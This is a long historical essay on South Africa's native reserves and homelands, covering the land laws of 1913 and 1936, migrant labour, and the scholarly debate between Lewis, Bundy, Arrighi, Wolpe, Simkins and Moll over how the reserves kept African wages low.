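# Native reserves, migrant labour and homelands in southern Africa: how formal self-government was kept powerless

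## What the reserves and homelands were

Native reserves were areas of South Africa that governments set aside by law for African occupation. They began in the nineteenth century as separate local arrangements, and in 1913 Parliament put them on a single list. From the 1950s the apartheid government built them up into ten ethnic territories, which it called homelands and its critics called bantustans. Each homeland eventually had salaried chiefs, a legislative assembly and a civil service. The government declared four of them independent between 1976 and 1981, but no other country recognised them. South Africa reincorporated all ten in April 1994, when it held its first election open to adults of every race.

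Neither "bantustan" nor "homeland" is a neutral term. According to themaximin, in *An Economic History of the Homelands*, a chapter of a master's dissertation, "bantustan" appeared in print as early as 1942. The National Party, the party of apartheid, also used the word until opponents made it an insult. The party then switched to "homeland", which implied a rural ethnic home even for Africans whose families had lived in Johannesburg for generations. People in these territories still seem to have preferred "homeland". The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) defines a homeland as a part of the Republic that earlier legislation treated as independent or self-governing, which leaves open whether it was ever either.

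### A white electorate and its demand for labour

Two British colonies, the Cape and Natal, joined two former Afrikaner republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, to form the Union of South Africa in 1910. The Afrikaners were white settlers of mostly Dutch descent, and Britain had defeated their republics in the war of 1899–1902. According to Feinberg and Horn's *South African Territorial Segregation*, about 70 per cent of the Union's people were African and about 20 per cent white, and whites already controlled more than 90 per cent of the land.

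They also controlled Parliament. Only whites could sit in it, and few other people could vote for it. The main exception for Africans was in the Cape, where a small and shrinking number of middle-class Africans qualified to vote. The government this electorate chose is usually called "Pretoria", after the administrative capital.

In the late nineteenth century, diamonds at Kimberley and gold on the Witwatersrand, the ridge on which Johannesburg stands, turned a farming region into a mining one. The mines could employ almost any number of men, and their owners wanted to keep wages low. The mining towns bought food, so white farmers wanted more workers too, and they disliked competing with African farmers who sold into the same market. The historian Colin Bundy, whom themaximin quotes, wrote that both farmers and mine-owners wanted Africans to part with more labour "at no increased price".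 An African family with enough land and cattle had little reason to accept those terms, so the amount of land Africans held affected the wages employers had to pay.

### The land laws of 1913 and 1936

Reserves were older than the Union. Theophilus Shepstone, a colonial official, ran a system of them in Natal from the mid-nineteenth century. As early as 1849 Earl Grey, the British minister responsible for the colonies, thought it desirable that the people in them should have to work for others to live. Africans had also kept or regained land in other ways. The two Afrikaner republics had granted some of it, trustees in the Transvaal held land on behalf of African owners, and Africans in the Cape and Natal had bought farms. Most of the African land that survived lay in the eastern half of the country.

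The Natives Land Act of 1913 listed this patchwork of reserves in a schedule. Under its wording, given in Politicsweb's *1913 Natives Land Act*, "a native" could not buy or hire land outside the scheduled areas from anyone who was not a native, and nobody else could acquire land inside them. The Governor-General could approve exceptions to both rules.

The Act's definition of "hire" covered rent paid in money or in a share of the crop, so the ban included sharecropping. It did not cover payment through the labour of the tenant and his family. An African living on a white farm counted as a farm labourer only if he worked for the farmer at least ninety days a year and paid no other rent. The Act also exempted anyone in the Cape whom its restrictions would have prevented from qualifying for the vote. Historians disagree about whether farmers, mine-owners or believers in segregation did most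 to bring the law about.

The scheduled reserves covered just over 7 per cent of the country, but many Africans still lived and farmed outside them. Most of the land taken from Africans had been taken before the Act. Whites Writing Whiteness' *‘Natives’ Land Act, 1913* describes the Act as recognising dispossession already in progress more than causing it. The purchase ban also did not hold everywhere. Feinberg and Horn examined the government's yearly reports to Parliament on exceptions, along with the deeds of the farms concerned, and found that African landownership outside the Transvaal reserves had grown after 1913.

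Officials knew that the reserves were already overcrowded. The Act set up a commission under Sir William Beaumont to find more land, and it reported in 1916. Parliament debated the proposals in 1917 without passing them, and local committees reviewed them in 1918, also without result. Parliament did not provide for the extra land until the Native Trust and Land Act of 1936, which created a state trust to buy it.

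Figures for the final share vary. The Dictionary of South African English's *Land Act* entry puts the 1913 reserves at 10.5 million morgen (a morgen is about 2.1 acres), or 7.4 per cent of the country, and the 1936 addition at 7.25 million morgen, for a total of about 12.5 per cent. Other accounts give 13 per cent, and themaximin gets 13.7 per cent from a map of the homelands. Part of the gap is probably because some figures measure the quota set by law and others measure the land inside the final boundaries. The trust bought land slowly and was still making purchases towards the quota in the 1970s.

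In the same year Parliament took the vote away from Africans in the Cape and gave them a few white representatives and a Natives Representative Council, which could only advise the government. *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025) recounts that the council's members called it a "toy telephone" because they talked into it and nobody in government seemed to hear. In 1946 the council suspended its work in protest.

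### From reserves to homelands, 1948 to 1994

The National Party won the 1948 election by a small margin, with much of its support coming from white farmers in the Transvaal. Its slogan was apartheid, Afrikaans for "separateness". It promised those farmers stricter influx control, the pass laws and permits that controlled which Africans could live and work in towns. As Evans insists, the party had no plan for independent homelands, even though the laws look like steps in a single design when read in order.

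The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 set up tribal authorities, local bodies of a chief and councillors who answered to the government. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister behind it, abolished the Natives Representative Council in the same year. On Evans' reading, he neither foresaw nor wanted ethnic self-government at that point, but by the end of the decade he was prime minister and it was his policy. African nationalism was growing at home, colonies were becoming independent abroad, and the government needed some reply to the charge that most of the population had no vote. Its reply was the Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959, which was to give Africans votes and assemblies of their own in eight "national units" that corresponded to official ethnic groups. The Act also repealed the 1936 law that had given them their few white representatives in Parliament.

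A government commission under F. R. Tomlinson had concluded in 1955 that the reserves could become viable only with heavy public investment in farming and industry. Verwoerd rejected this economic half of the scheme, refusing to approve industrial development on that scale. Tomlinson's programme might well have failed anyway, since it left the division of land and power unchanged, but without it the new governments went on to rule places where most households lived on wages earned elsewhere.

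The Transkei, the largest and least broken-up of the reserves, was the first to get self-government. In 1963 it received a constitution and an assembly dominated by unelected chiefs. The others followed in the 1970s and early 1980s. John Vorster, who succeeded Verwoerd in 1966, pushed for full independence for the homelands in the hope of foreign recognition. A 1970 law made every black South African a citizen of a homeland, wherever they lived.

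The structure lasted about thirty years. By the late 1980s, strikes, protests and lack of money had brought the homeland governments into crisis, and their future became one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations to end apartheid. The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (South African Department of Justice, 1993) took effect on 27 April 1994 and dissolved the homelands into a single state with one citizenship.

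These are the main laws:

- Natives Land Act, 1913: listed the reserves and banned most land deals between Africans and others across their boundaries.
- Natives (Urban Areas) Act, 1923: extended government control over Africans' movement into towns.
- Native Administration Act, 1927: confirmed the government's power to appoint and dismiss chiefs, and let it authorise them to hear civil claims between Africans, as the text in LawLibrary's *Black Administration Act, 1927* (1927) provides.
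- Native Trust and Land Act, 1936: provided for the enlargement of the reserves to about 13 per cent of the country.
- Representation of Natives Act, 1936: ended the African vote in the Cape.
- Bantu Authorities Act, 1951: created tribal authorities, with regional and territorial authorities above them.
- Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act, 1959: divided Africans into national units and ended their representation in Parliament.
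- Transkei Constitution Act, 1963: set up the first homeland legislature.
- Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970: made every black South African a citizen of a homeland.
- Bantu Homelands Constitution Act, 1971: laid down the stages towards self-government for the homelands other than Transkei.
- Abolition of Racially Based Land Measures Act, 1991: repealed both Land Acts.
- Constitution of 1993: reincorporated the homelands from April 1994.

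### Ten territories in 78 pieces

The eight units of 1959 became ten homelands. People know the four that accepted independence by their initials, as the TBVC states.

| Homeland | Official ethnic group | Self-government | Declared independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkei | Xhosa | 1963 | 1976 |
| Bophuthatswana | Tswana | 1972 | 1977 |
| Venda | Venda | 1973 | 1979 |
| Ciskei | Xhosa | 1972 | 1981 |
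| Lebowa | Northern Sotho | 1972 | – |
| Gazankulu | Tsonga | 1973 | – |
| Qwaqwa | Southern Sotho | 1974 | – |
| KwaZulu | Zulu | 1977 | – |
| KwaNdebele | Ndebele | 1981 | – |
| KaNgwane | Swazi | 1984 | – |

The homelands were so fragmented that they hardly look like countries on a map. themaximin counts 78 separate pieces, 42 of them belonging to KwaZulu. The average piece was 186 kilometres in a straight line from the nearest of South Africa's twenty most populous cities, and further by road. A few were very close to a city. KwaZulu, for example, included KwaMashu and Umlazi, two African townships on the edge of Durban. By 1991 about 47 per cent of South Africa's population officially lived in the homelands, which covered roughly one-eighth of the country's land.

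The fragmentation was partly inherited from the nineteenth century, but later choices preserved it. The table has two Xhosa homelands, Transkei and Ciskei, which makes little sense if the aim was one territory for each people. Kaiser Matanzima, the chief who led Transkei, wanted to rule both, but a corridor of profitable white-owned dairy farms lay between them, and the South African government would not make the farmers give up their land. Evans adds a second reason: Matanzima publicly objected to having large numbers of evicted people sent to Transkei, and a separate Ciskei could receive them.

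South Africa's mines also recruited workers from outside the country's own reserves. Some came from Basutoland (now Lesotho), a British territory surrounded by South Africa. Between the world wars the mines recruited increasingly in Mozambique, then under Portuguese rule, and Nyasaland (now Malawi), where they faced less competition for labour. Basutoland, Bechuanaland (now Botswana) and Swaziland (now Eswatini) were the High Commission Territories, which Britain governed separately from the Union, and migrants came from all three. Britain's announcement of self-government for these territories in 1959 hurried the South African government into passing its own Act that year. South African officials also hoped that if other countries accepted a state as small as Lesotho, they might accept Transkei. South West Africa (now Namibia), under South African rule since the First World War, got ethnic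 homelands after a commission recommended them in the 1960s. Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), a British colony with a settler government, also had native reserves, and from 1930 it had its own law dividing the land by race.

### What they could decide

Most of these places were labour reserves, territories whose people could not live from the land alone and so had to send workers to an economy elsewhere. Basutoland was one as much as Transkei was, so a territory could have a separate flag and a recognised border and still be a labour reserve. Inside South Africa the reserves were also a managed traditional sector, a customary economy and authority that an outside government preserves, confines and directs for its own purposes. The South African government kept chiefs and communal land tenure instead of abolishing them, drew the boundaries around them, and dismissed many of the chiefs who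 defied it.

Steve Biko, the leader of the Black Consciousness movement, called the homelands the "greatest single fraud ever invented by white politicians". Evans agrees that most people saw them as illegitimate, but she thinks "fraud" is too simple because the institutions had real functions. Homeland governments hired teachers and nurses, issued trading licences and built townships. Chiefs decided who got a plot to live on and, through tribal labour bureaux, helped decide who got a contract to work in the mines. Anyone who needed a house or a job had to take these powers seriously.

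Pretoria decided how much land the homelands had, which of their citizens could live near a job in Johannesburg, and how much money to add to the meagre taxes their governments raised. Homeland leaders bargained over some of this, and campaigns by Swazi and Ndebele groups helped create KaNgwane and KwaNdebele, but Pretoria could always refuse. The question is which decisions the homelands could make, and how they came to lack nearly all those that determined how their people made a living.

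## Labour reserve: land, taxes and the end of independent farming

In a labour reserve, most households cannot feed themselves and pay their taxes unless some members leave to work elsewhere. People there may still farm, as many households in the South African reserves did.

A subsistence economy without wage work differs from a labour reserve because people there grow what they need and have little use for money. Pondoland, on the coast of what became the Transkei, was roughly like this until the Cape annexed it in 1894. In a peasant farming area, people need money to pay taxes and buy goods from traders, but they can get it by selling crops and animals. Some also go out to work, but they can stay at home if the pay is bad because they have a good outside option, meaning what a person can live on if he refuses the job offered. Much of the eastern Cape was a peasant farming area in the 1870s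 and a labour reserve by the 1920s.

### Lewis's model: farm earnings as a floor under wages

According to the United Nations (2008), the economist W. Arthur Lewis had wondered since his early years on the Caribbean island of St Lucia, where he grew up, why sugar workers worked so hard for so little. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, divided a poor economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector consists of mines, plantations and factories that use capital and hire workers. The subsistence sector is mostly family farms with very little capital. His central claim about wages is that what people can earn in the subsistence sector determines what the capitalist sector has to pay.

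A farming family shares its harvest, so each member consumes roughly the average. A man who leaves gives up that share, even if the others could bring in almost the same harvest without him, so he will not leave for a wage worth less. Lewis thought employers usually had to pay at least 30 per cent more than farm earnings, partly because towns were expensive and partly because people disliked regimented work. Employers hire until the last worker produces only as much as he is paid, and they keep the surplus that the others produce. If they reinvest it, they can hire more people at the same wage for as long as the farms have people willing to come, which is what Lewis meant by an "unlimited" supply of labour.

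Some invented figures show how farm earnings can change the wage a mine must pay, even when the mine and the work stay the same. Suppose a farm gives each adult the equivalent of £10 a year, and the mine must pay about £13 to attract workers. If better seed raises farm earnings to £15, the mine must pay £19.50, which adds £6,500 to its yearly wage bill for 1,000 workers. If the family loses land and farm earnings fall to £6, the mine can hire workers for £7.80.

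Employers therefore gain when traditional farming stays poor, as Lewis argued. He wrote that plantation owners had no interest in new seeds or techniques reaching peasants, and that those with influence in government would not use it to expand agricultural advice. He also wrote that every imperial power in modern Africa had impoverished the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people to work for employers.

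He did not think his assumption of plentiful labour held everywhere. He wrote that it suited Egypt, India and Jamaica, but that parts of Africa had an acute shortage of male labour. If male labour was scarce in southern Africa when the mines opened, something must have made it plentiful later, and the model starts after that change.

### African farmers in the Cape

Bundy, in *The Response of African Peasants in the Cape to Economic Changes, 1870-1910*, went through colonial reports and found that African farmers had responded to new markets quickly and, for about a generation, with a lot of success. This contradicted historians' long-held view that African farming had failed by itself. Chachage, in *Historicizing the African Peasantry with Colin Bundy*, describes the liberal school of South African history as holding that the tribal economy was inherently weak and that Africans could neither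 adapt it nor give it up.

The Mfengu, who settled at Peddie in the Ciskei in 1835, did well early on. By 1865 about thirty of them owned farms of 500 to 1,000 acres there and were selling maize, millet and fodder. In Fingoland, a Mfengu area across the Kei river, about 6,000 heads of family owned 182,000 sheep in the early 1870s, and in 1870 the area sold wool worth £60,000. Herschel district sold 6,000 bags of wheat, 30,000 bags of corn and 1,000 bales of wool in 1873, after the diamond discoveries had ended a depression in the Cape.

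Ordinary households kept their communal land and sold the produce they did not need. A much smaller group of "progressive farmers" bought land, fenced it, hired workers and produced for sale. One of them, S. Sonjica, later explained in a speech how he had started. He sent part of his wages home to his father, as custom required, and secretly banked the rest until he had £80, which he spent on oxen and a plough so that he could stop working for wages. In time he had £1,000 and a farm.

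Some of Bundy's evidence is praise from magistrates, such as one at Queenstown who thought Africans produced more than Europeans "man for man, and acre for acre". This praise is weaker evidence than the sales and land purchases. As Bundy points out, many officials wanted to create a class of landed Africans as allies against the chiefs, so they had a reason to notice success.

In the chapter titles of *The rise and fall of the South African peasantry*, Bundy dates the expansion to 1870–90 and calls 1890–1913 "the crucial years" in the Cape. The change is clearest in the figures for Alice, a small town in the Ciskei. In 1875 African farmers there sold produce worth £19,273 and spent £21,073 in the town's stores, about a fifth of it on food. In 1925 they sold £10,376 worth and spent £20,048, including £12,748 on food, which was more than they earned from their farms. The gap between farm sales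 and spending had grown from £1,800 to nearly £9,700, and wages presumably covered most of it. Prices changed over those fifty years, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but this does not affect the comparison of food bought with produce sold in the same year.

### Rhodesia: labour shortage came first

The economist William J. Barber used Lewis's model to explain how Africans in Southern Rhodesia became wage workers. In his account, they began with a self-sufficient economy and modest wants. When Europeans introduced money, Africans were slow to respond and needed "prodding" from the tax collector. After that, they took jobs whenever doing so raised their family's total income. Barber assumed that women did most of the routine farm work, so half the men could be away for a full year without reducing the harvest. Employers could therefore hire more workers without raising wages until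 they needed more than half the men, which he thought happened in the late 1940s. Real wages rose after 1950, which fits his account.

Arrighi (1970), in *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective*, argued that African labour in Rhodesia was scarce at first and became plentiful later, the reverse of Barber's account. Employers were acutely short of African workers in 1896–1903, 1905–11 and 1916–19. Arrighi also argued that men among the Shona, the majority group, did not have half their time free. They helped with planting and harvesting, hunted, herded, wove, made nets, worked iron, settled disputes and decided when to move a village.

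Africans were already responding to the market during the early shortages by selling food. Arrighi uses this as evidence against a reply Barber could make, that the shortages were simply the slow response he had described. In 1903 Africans earned an estimated £350,000 from grain, other produce and livestock, and they supplied most of the food the mines needed. Contemporaries reckoned that earning a given sum in wages took about three times as much effort as earning it from produce, so by that estimate it was sensible to refuse a mining job.

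Ndebele men went out to work more than Shona men did. Arrighi attributes this to the losses of the upper Ndebele castes under white rule. Settlers had taken much of their land and cattle, while most Shona could at first stay on their ancestral land. The comparison suggests that losing land and cattle pushed men into wage work, but it can't isolate that effect, because the same Ndebele had also lost the tribute and raiding that had supported them.

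Wages did not follow Lewis's model either. They rose during the first shortage, but a financial crisis in 1903–04 forced mining companies to cut costs, and the companies organised to act as a single buyer of African labour. By 1922, after fifteen years in which labour had mostly been short, real wages were lower than in 1904. Employers had settled on a customary wage that fed one man at work and left a little for his family's most urgent cash needs. Once they had agreed not to compete on pay, they needed another way to get more workers, and Arrighi thinks government policy provided it. In his account, political mechanisms, more than market ones, steadily widened the gap between what a worker could produce on a peasant farm and in a capitalist business.

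Arrighi accepts that the Rhodesian economy then worked much as Lewis described for about two decades, so he mainly disputes Barber's explanation of how it got there. He also accuses Lewis of treating the growth of capitalism as a product of free market choices, which seems a bit unfair because Lewis had listed land seizure, forced labour and taxes. Clarke (1976) found the case against Barber convincing on the facts but thought Arrighi had not criticised Lewis's two-sector theory enough.

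### Taxes, small plots and closed markets

A hut tax charged a household for each of its huts, usually in colonial money. Natal had one by the 1850s, at ten shillings a hut according to themaximin. The tax forced people to find cash, but they could sell grain or cattle instead of working in a mine. In Pondoland after 1894, people did both. Several districts were exporting grain by 1900, while men were leaving for Johannesburg. But the tax was a fixed sum that did not fall when the harvest or the price of grain did. Bundy found that during depressions traders would not pay cash for grain, and people had to sell livestock to pay their taxes. A family that did this more than once would have fewer animals to farm with and more need of wages the next year.

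The effect of a tax thus depended on how easily people could earn money from farming, which the Cape government heavily influenced. The plots it allocated shrank over time. It gave Mfengu settlers in the Ciskei 40 to 80 acres each in the 1850s and 1860s. In 1882 a commission placed 700 "loyal natives" in Tembuland on holdings of one to 15 morgen, or about two to 32 acres.

The Glen Grey Act of 1894, which Cecil Rhodes promoted as prime minister of the Cape, went further by limiting each grant of land to four morgen, about eight and a half acres, and each man to one lot. It applied first to a district near Queenstown where, a generation earlier, individual African farmers had kept between 500 and 1,500 sheep. Individual ownership might have helped a good farmer, but the one-lot rule stopped him from buying out his neighbour and expanding. The Act also imposed a labour tax of ten shillings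 a year on men who had not gone out to work, though officials barely enforced it and the Cape later repealed it. The limit on plots mattered more, because few of the men who received a home and a field could make a living from them.

At least some people wanted to keep Africans from living by farming alone. In evidence to a commission in 1903–05, Richard Rose-Innes proposed settling Africans near industrial centres on plots not "sufficiently big to enable a man to become a farmer". The wife and children would stay there while the man went out to work. By Lewis's logic, employers simply want farm earnings to be low. Rose-Innes wanted them low but not zero, and Harold Wolpe later built a theory of cheap labour on that distinction. Some officials resented African success itself. The magistrate of Beaufort West complained that each wealthy African "looks upon himself as an independent farmer".

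Selling crops also became harder. Railways mostly bypassed the African areas, and an ox-wagon could not compete with a train. On the diamond fields, American wheat railed up from Cape Town undercut wheat from Basutoland. Local traders, who were often the only buyers, might pay £1 for a bag of grain and later sell grain at £3. The customs tariff let in European farm implements free but put 25 per cent on hoes meant for African use. African farmers had no say over the tariff or railway routes, which did as much as anything inside a reserve to determine whether farming there would pay.

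Bundy calls the loss of land the most important of ten causes, but that ranking is open to doubt. The Cape had taken much of the land before the good years of the 1870s, so conquest alone cannot explain a decline that came mainly in the 1890s. Population growth, further confiscation after the war of 1877–78 and the loss of markets probably contributed too. The German settlers in the Ciskei are another reason for doubt. Bundy cites them to show that African farmers did as well as Europeans, but by the twentieth century the Germans were also struggling, despite state help, better access to markets and larger grants than most Africans had. Small farms there may have been in trouble whoever owned them.

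He does include drought, cattle disease and causes internal to African society, such as reliance on a single crop, cattle kept for reasons other than profit, the subdivision of land and the duty to support poor relatives. He also described the paper as an early one that already needed modification. In a later essay, *Casting a long shadow*, Bundy accepts that smallholder production in the reserves stayed fairly constant until the 1950s, apart from droughts. With more people to feed, a constant harvest still meant less for each of them. This decline was enough to create a labour reserve, but it was less dramatic than the collapse of a peasantry.

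### The 1913 Act: what it changed and who wanted it

By 1913 the reserves already depended on wages. The Natives Land Act had more to do with Africans who lived elsewhere, and figures from the commission that the Act set up show how many there were. Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Natives' Land Act* gives them as percentages of each province's African population:

| Province | Reserves, missions and African-owned farms | White-owned farms | White-owned farms with only African occupants | State land | Towns |
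|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape | 75.7 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Natal | 52 | 33.1 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Transvaal | 25.1 | 29.6 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 23.3 |
| Orange Free State | 6.6 | 79.4 | 0 | – | 14 |
| Union | 48.6 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 12.2 |

Africans occupied white-owned land on different terms, and white farmers had a different complaint about each. Cash tenants, whom farmers called squatters, paid rent in money and so had little reason to work for anyone. Sharecroppers gave the owner part of the crop, usually about half, and some in the Free State were richer than their Afrikaner neighbours, whom the war of 1899–1902 had ruined. Labour tenants worked a set number of days, typically sixty or ninety a year, and farmers wanted more. Africans who could afford to buy a farm competed with whites for land. The Act's bans on purchase, cash rent and sharecropping match these complaints almost one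 for one, and they left labour as the only legal rent.

The Act took effect unevenly. In parts of the Free State the ban on sharecropping applied at once, and farmers evicted hundreds of families. Sol Plaatje described their journeys along the roads in *Native Life in South Africa*. Sharecropping could continue in Natal and the Transvaal. South African History Online's *Intervention from Above* explains that the drafters delayed enforcing the tenancy rules until the state had found more land for the reserves. Even in the Free State, some sharecroppers were still farming in the 1940s. In *What did Sol Plaatje Find on his Journey through South Africa?*, Fourie calls the Act one of the most consequential laws the Union passed but thinks it had no immediate impact.

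Historians used to explain laws like this by the racial attitudes of Afrikaner farmers on the old frontier. Beinart and Dubow (1995) recount in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa* that Marxist historians in the 1970s asked instead who profited. Martin Legassick and Marian Lacey were among those who saw the reserves as chiefly the work of mining companies that wanted cheap migrant labour. Evans counters this view by citing Harvey Feinberg, who found no evidence that mining companies lobbied for the Act but found that Free State farmers pressed hard for it. Timothy Keegan, William Beinart and Peter Delius also give farmers the larger role, and Evans adds the influence of imperial "humanitarians".

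The wording of the Act seems to favour the farmers' side. Farmers and mines were competing for the same men, and a rule that gives a family land only in return for work on the farm keeps its labour away from the mines, so a mining company is unlikely to have designed it. However, mine-owners could have benefited from the ban on buying land outside the reserves without having asked for it, because it left potential mineworkers with fewer alternatives. The lack of a recorded lobby shows that mine-owners did not press for the Act in public, but it is weaker evidence of whether ministers had their needs in mind. Whites Writing Whiteness argues that separating land from labour as motives misses the point, because in a settler economy each implied the other. This is fair about motives, but it does not settle whose demands Parliament was answering.

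Beinart and Delius (2014), in *The Historical Context and Legacy of the Natives Land Act of 1913*, call the Act "a holding operation and statement of intent". In a Mail & Guardian article for a general audience, *1913 land act* (2013), they reject the common claim that it destroyed a surplus-producing African peasantry. They say the African elite was by then looking mainly to education and the professions. They think the best prospects for competitive African farming lay with the sharecroppers, who had access to more land and no chief over them, and whom the Act undermined over several decades. Their objection applies more to the popular version of Bundy's argument than to Bundy's own, which dates the decline before 1913. The elite's turn to the professions also fits Bundy's point that enterprising young people left farming as it became harder to make a living from it, and may have been partly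 a result of the decline.

### The land promised in 1936

Parliament took 23 years to authorise the extra land, and the state trust took decades more to buy it, while the reserves' population kept growing. The trust still bought a lot of land in some places. In the Transvaal, according to the Mail & Guardian, it added 444,870 hectares to the 912,971 reserved in 1913, an increase of nearly half.

Some of the reserve land was good, though people often say it was all poor. Beinart and Delius point to substantial areas of good farmland in the heart of the old African kingdoms. Bundy goes further and says the reserves' final 13 per cent of the country made up about half of all the land with enough rain for crops. If he is right, the reserves' problem was mainly overcrowding, along with small plots and poor access to markets.

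The 1936 law was not meant to bring back the independent farmer. It confirmed labour tenancy on white farms, which Evans describes as a concession to farmers who wanted protection from the higher wages paid by mines and industry. The trust did not transfer ownership of the land it bought to the people who farmed it. A 1939 official report cited by Bundy said the new land was for everyone in the reserves, not for "a comparatively small section of advanced natives". Sharing it out that way was fairer to the poorest households, but it left someone like Sonjica, with savings and a plough, very little room to expand.

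## The claim that the reserves subsidised low wages

While men were away earning wages, their relatives in the reserves grew some food, raised the children and looked after the old. Harold Wolpe, a former South African opposition activist who became an academic in Britain, thought this unpaid support explained why African labour was so cheap. His article *Capitalism and Cheap Labour Power in South Africa* (1972), which Beinart and Dubow reprint in shortened form, is the best-known version of the claim that the reserves subsidised wages. White (2025) reports in *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology* that other scholars have cited it more than two thousand times.

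### Wolpe's argument

A wage subsidy, in this sense, is any part of the upkeep of a worker and his family that someone other than his employer provides. The idea comes from Karl Marx's theory of wages. As White explains it, an employer buys a person's capacity to work, and the wage has to cover the cost of maintaining that capacity, including raising the next generation of workers. Marxists call this upkeep the reproduction of labour. Workers who own nothing have to buy all of it with their wages. The migrants in South Africa's mines usually had a field at home, or a claim to one, and Wolpe asked how that affected their pay.

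He first listed what the migrants' families did. They grew food, raised and taught the children, nursed the sick, supported the old, and took in the migrants between contracts. Neither the mines nor the government had to pay for any of this.

Wolpe therefore argued that an employer could pay a man roughly what he needed for himself. His best evidence is a statement that the Chamber of Mines, the mine-owners' organisation, gave to a commission on mine wages in 1944. The Chamber said that migrancy let the mines "obtain unskilled labour at a rate less than ordinarily paid in industry". It warned that if workers stopped going home, they would lose their other means of support, settle permanently on the Witwatersrand and need more money. The companies were defending low pay, so they had a reason to exaggerate what families grew, but they plainly understood that they benefited from migrancy.

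The arrangement could last only if relatives kept sharing with absent men, each family had some land, and the land produced the right amount. If harvests were too good, men would stay at home, and if they were too poor, the wage would have to pay for everything. Wolpe read the segregation laws with these conditions in mind. The ban on whites acquiring reserve land stopped the reserves from shrinking further. The one-plot rule kept land spread among many families, and the government's recognition of chiefs and customary law helped maintain family obligations. He concluded that the crucial function of segregation was to maintain farming and family life in the reserves so that they could keep supporting migrant workers.

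He ended his argument with the breakdown of this system. More people had to live on a fixed area of land, many of the strongest adults were away, and the government spent very little on African farming. In the Ciskei in the late 1940s, nearly a third of families had no arable land. In the Ciskei district of Keiskammahoek, 29 per cent of married men owned no cattle and another 33 per cent owned one to five. Meanwhile, the urban share of the African population rose from 12.6 per cent in 1911 to 23.7 per cent in 1946, and a growing number of these townspeople had no farm to fall back on.

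Workers who lost the support of a farm needed higher wages, and in the 1940s they fought for them. Strikes by Africans led to the loss of about 1.7 million man-hours between 1940 and 1949, ten times as many as in the previous decade. Wolpe argued that apartheid was a response to this conflict. The new government outlawed African strikes, tightened the pass laws and set up labour bureaux to send workers where employers wanted them. Coercion thus held down wages that workers had once been able to live on because their families also farmed. Wolpe held that segregation and apartheid had the same aim but rested on different foundations, contrary to the common view that apartheid was just segregation under a new name with fewer loopholes.

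### Two different floors under the wage

In Lewis's model, too, employers gain when African farming is poor, so the two arguments are easily confused. To see the difference, suppose a household needs 100 a year to live on. It grows H if the man stays at home, and a smaller amount, A, if he leaves and his wife and relatives go on farming without him.

Lewis asked what would persuade the man to go. If the family pools what it has, and we leave aside his premium for town work, the wage must at least replace the lost harvest, H − A. Wolpe asked whether the family could live after the man had gone, which requires a wage of at least 100 − A. The lowest wage that meets both conditions is H or 100, whichever is larger, minus A.

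| Illustration | H | A | Wage that makes leaving worthwhile (H − A) | Wage that meets the family's needs (100 − A) | Lowest wage that does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough land | 120 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| After the family loses land | 70 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| After farming collapses | 30 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 90 |

Taking land from the family at first lowers the man's wage from 80 to 70, but once farming collapses it rises to 90. The subsidy, A, is largest when the household has plenty of land, but the wage is not at its lowest then because the man has a good alternative to wage work. An employer does best with a family that can't quite live without a wage but still grows a lot while the man is away, mostly through the work of women.

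The problem with the last row is that an employer may not have to pay 100 − A. A man offered less than H − A is better off at home, but a man offered less than 100 − A may still come. After the collapse he would gain by accepting 50, because his family would have 60 instead of 30, though still 40 less than it needs. An employer has to pay the full 90 only if he loses workers to hunger, workers organise, or the government makes him. Wolpe's account of the 1940s therefore requires the decline in harvests to have put real pressure on wages, which is why the strikes matter to it.

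### How much the reserves produced

Wolpe admitted that he had almost no direct data on whether migrants' own families were growing food in the early period. He inferred that they were, mainly from the fact that most mineworkers came from the reserves and went back to them. For evidence that output later fell, he relied on a series of government commissions that had all described the decline.

Some of the figures he used are weak evidence of a long decline. They show the reserves' maize harvest falling from 3.7 million bags in 1934 to 1.2 million in 1936, but it was back to 3 million by 1939. Moll's *No Blade of Grass* (1988), a study of farming in the Transkei, describes drought and locusts in 1935 and quotes an official report that called the 1936 harvest one of the poorest in the reserves' history. So most of the fall was due to a disaster from which farmers partly recovered.

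Charles Simkins's *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969* pointed out that scholars who agreed on little else, including Wolpe and the anthropologist Monica Wilson, agreed that reserve harvests had been falling for decades. To test this account, Simkins built a continuous series from the agricultural censuses, which began in 1918. According to Moll's summary of the results Simkins published in 1981, the reserves could not meet their own subsistence needs even in 1918, but they more or less maintained output per head for the next thirty years, and it fell sharply only after 1948.

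The finding about 1918 is compatible with Wolpe's argument, since a subsidy has to cover only part of a family's needs. The timing of the fall is much harder to reconcile with his argument, because he thought farming collapsed first and apartheid was the response. If output per head held up until 1948, its collapse cannot explain the policy that the new government brought in, and apartheid may itself have caused some of the collapse by forcing more people onto the same land. Bundy's later dating of the decline fits this, although he was describing total output.

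Moll thinks Simkins missed an earlier decline because he looked at output without considering the land and livestock used to produce it. The reserves grew by about 40 per cent between 1934 and 1948 as the state trust bought land. In the Transkei, which gained little of that land, people ploughed steep slopes and riverbanks, adding perhaps 60,000 hectares between 1931 and 1943. Migrants also kept buying cattle with their wages. Total output could therefore stay level while each field and each animal produced less. The condition of the animals certainly got worse. About 4.9 per cent of the Transkei's cattle died each year in the 1920s, compared with 9.2 per cent between 1936 and 1951, and by the 1950s an average animal weighed about 400 pounds, down from the 600 that had been common in the 1920s. Simkins estimated that livestock made up around two-thirds of the value of reserve farming, so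 counting cattle without allowing for their weight could be quite misleading.

Moll doesn't draw out another implication of the cattle purchases, which is that a cow a miner buys with his wages doesn't subsidise those wages. If families kept up their output by spending mine earnings on it, the reserves' net contribution was smaller than Simkins's totals suggest, and it was shrinking before 1948. This partly restores the case for Wolpe's dating, but nobody has a good measure of how much migrants spent.

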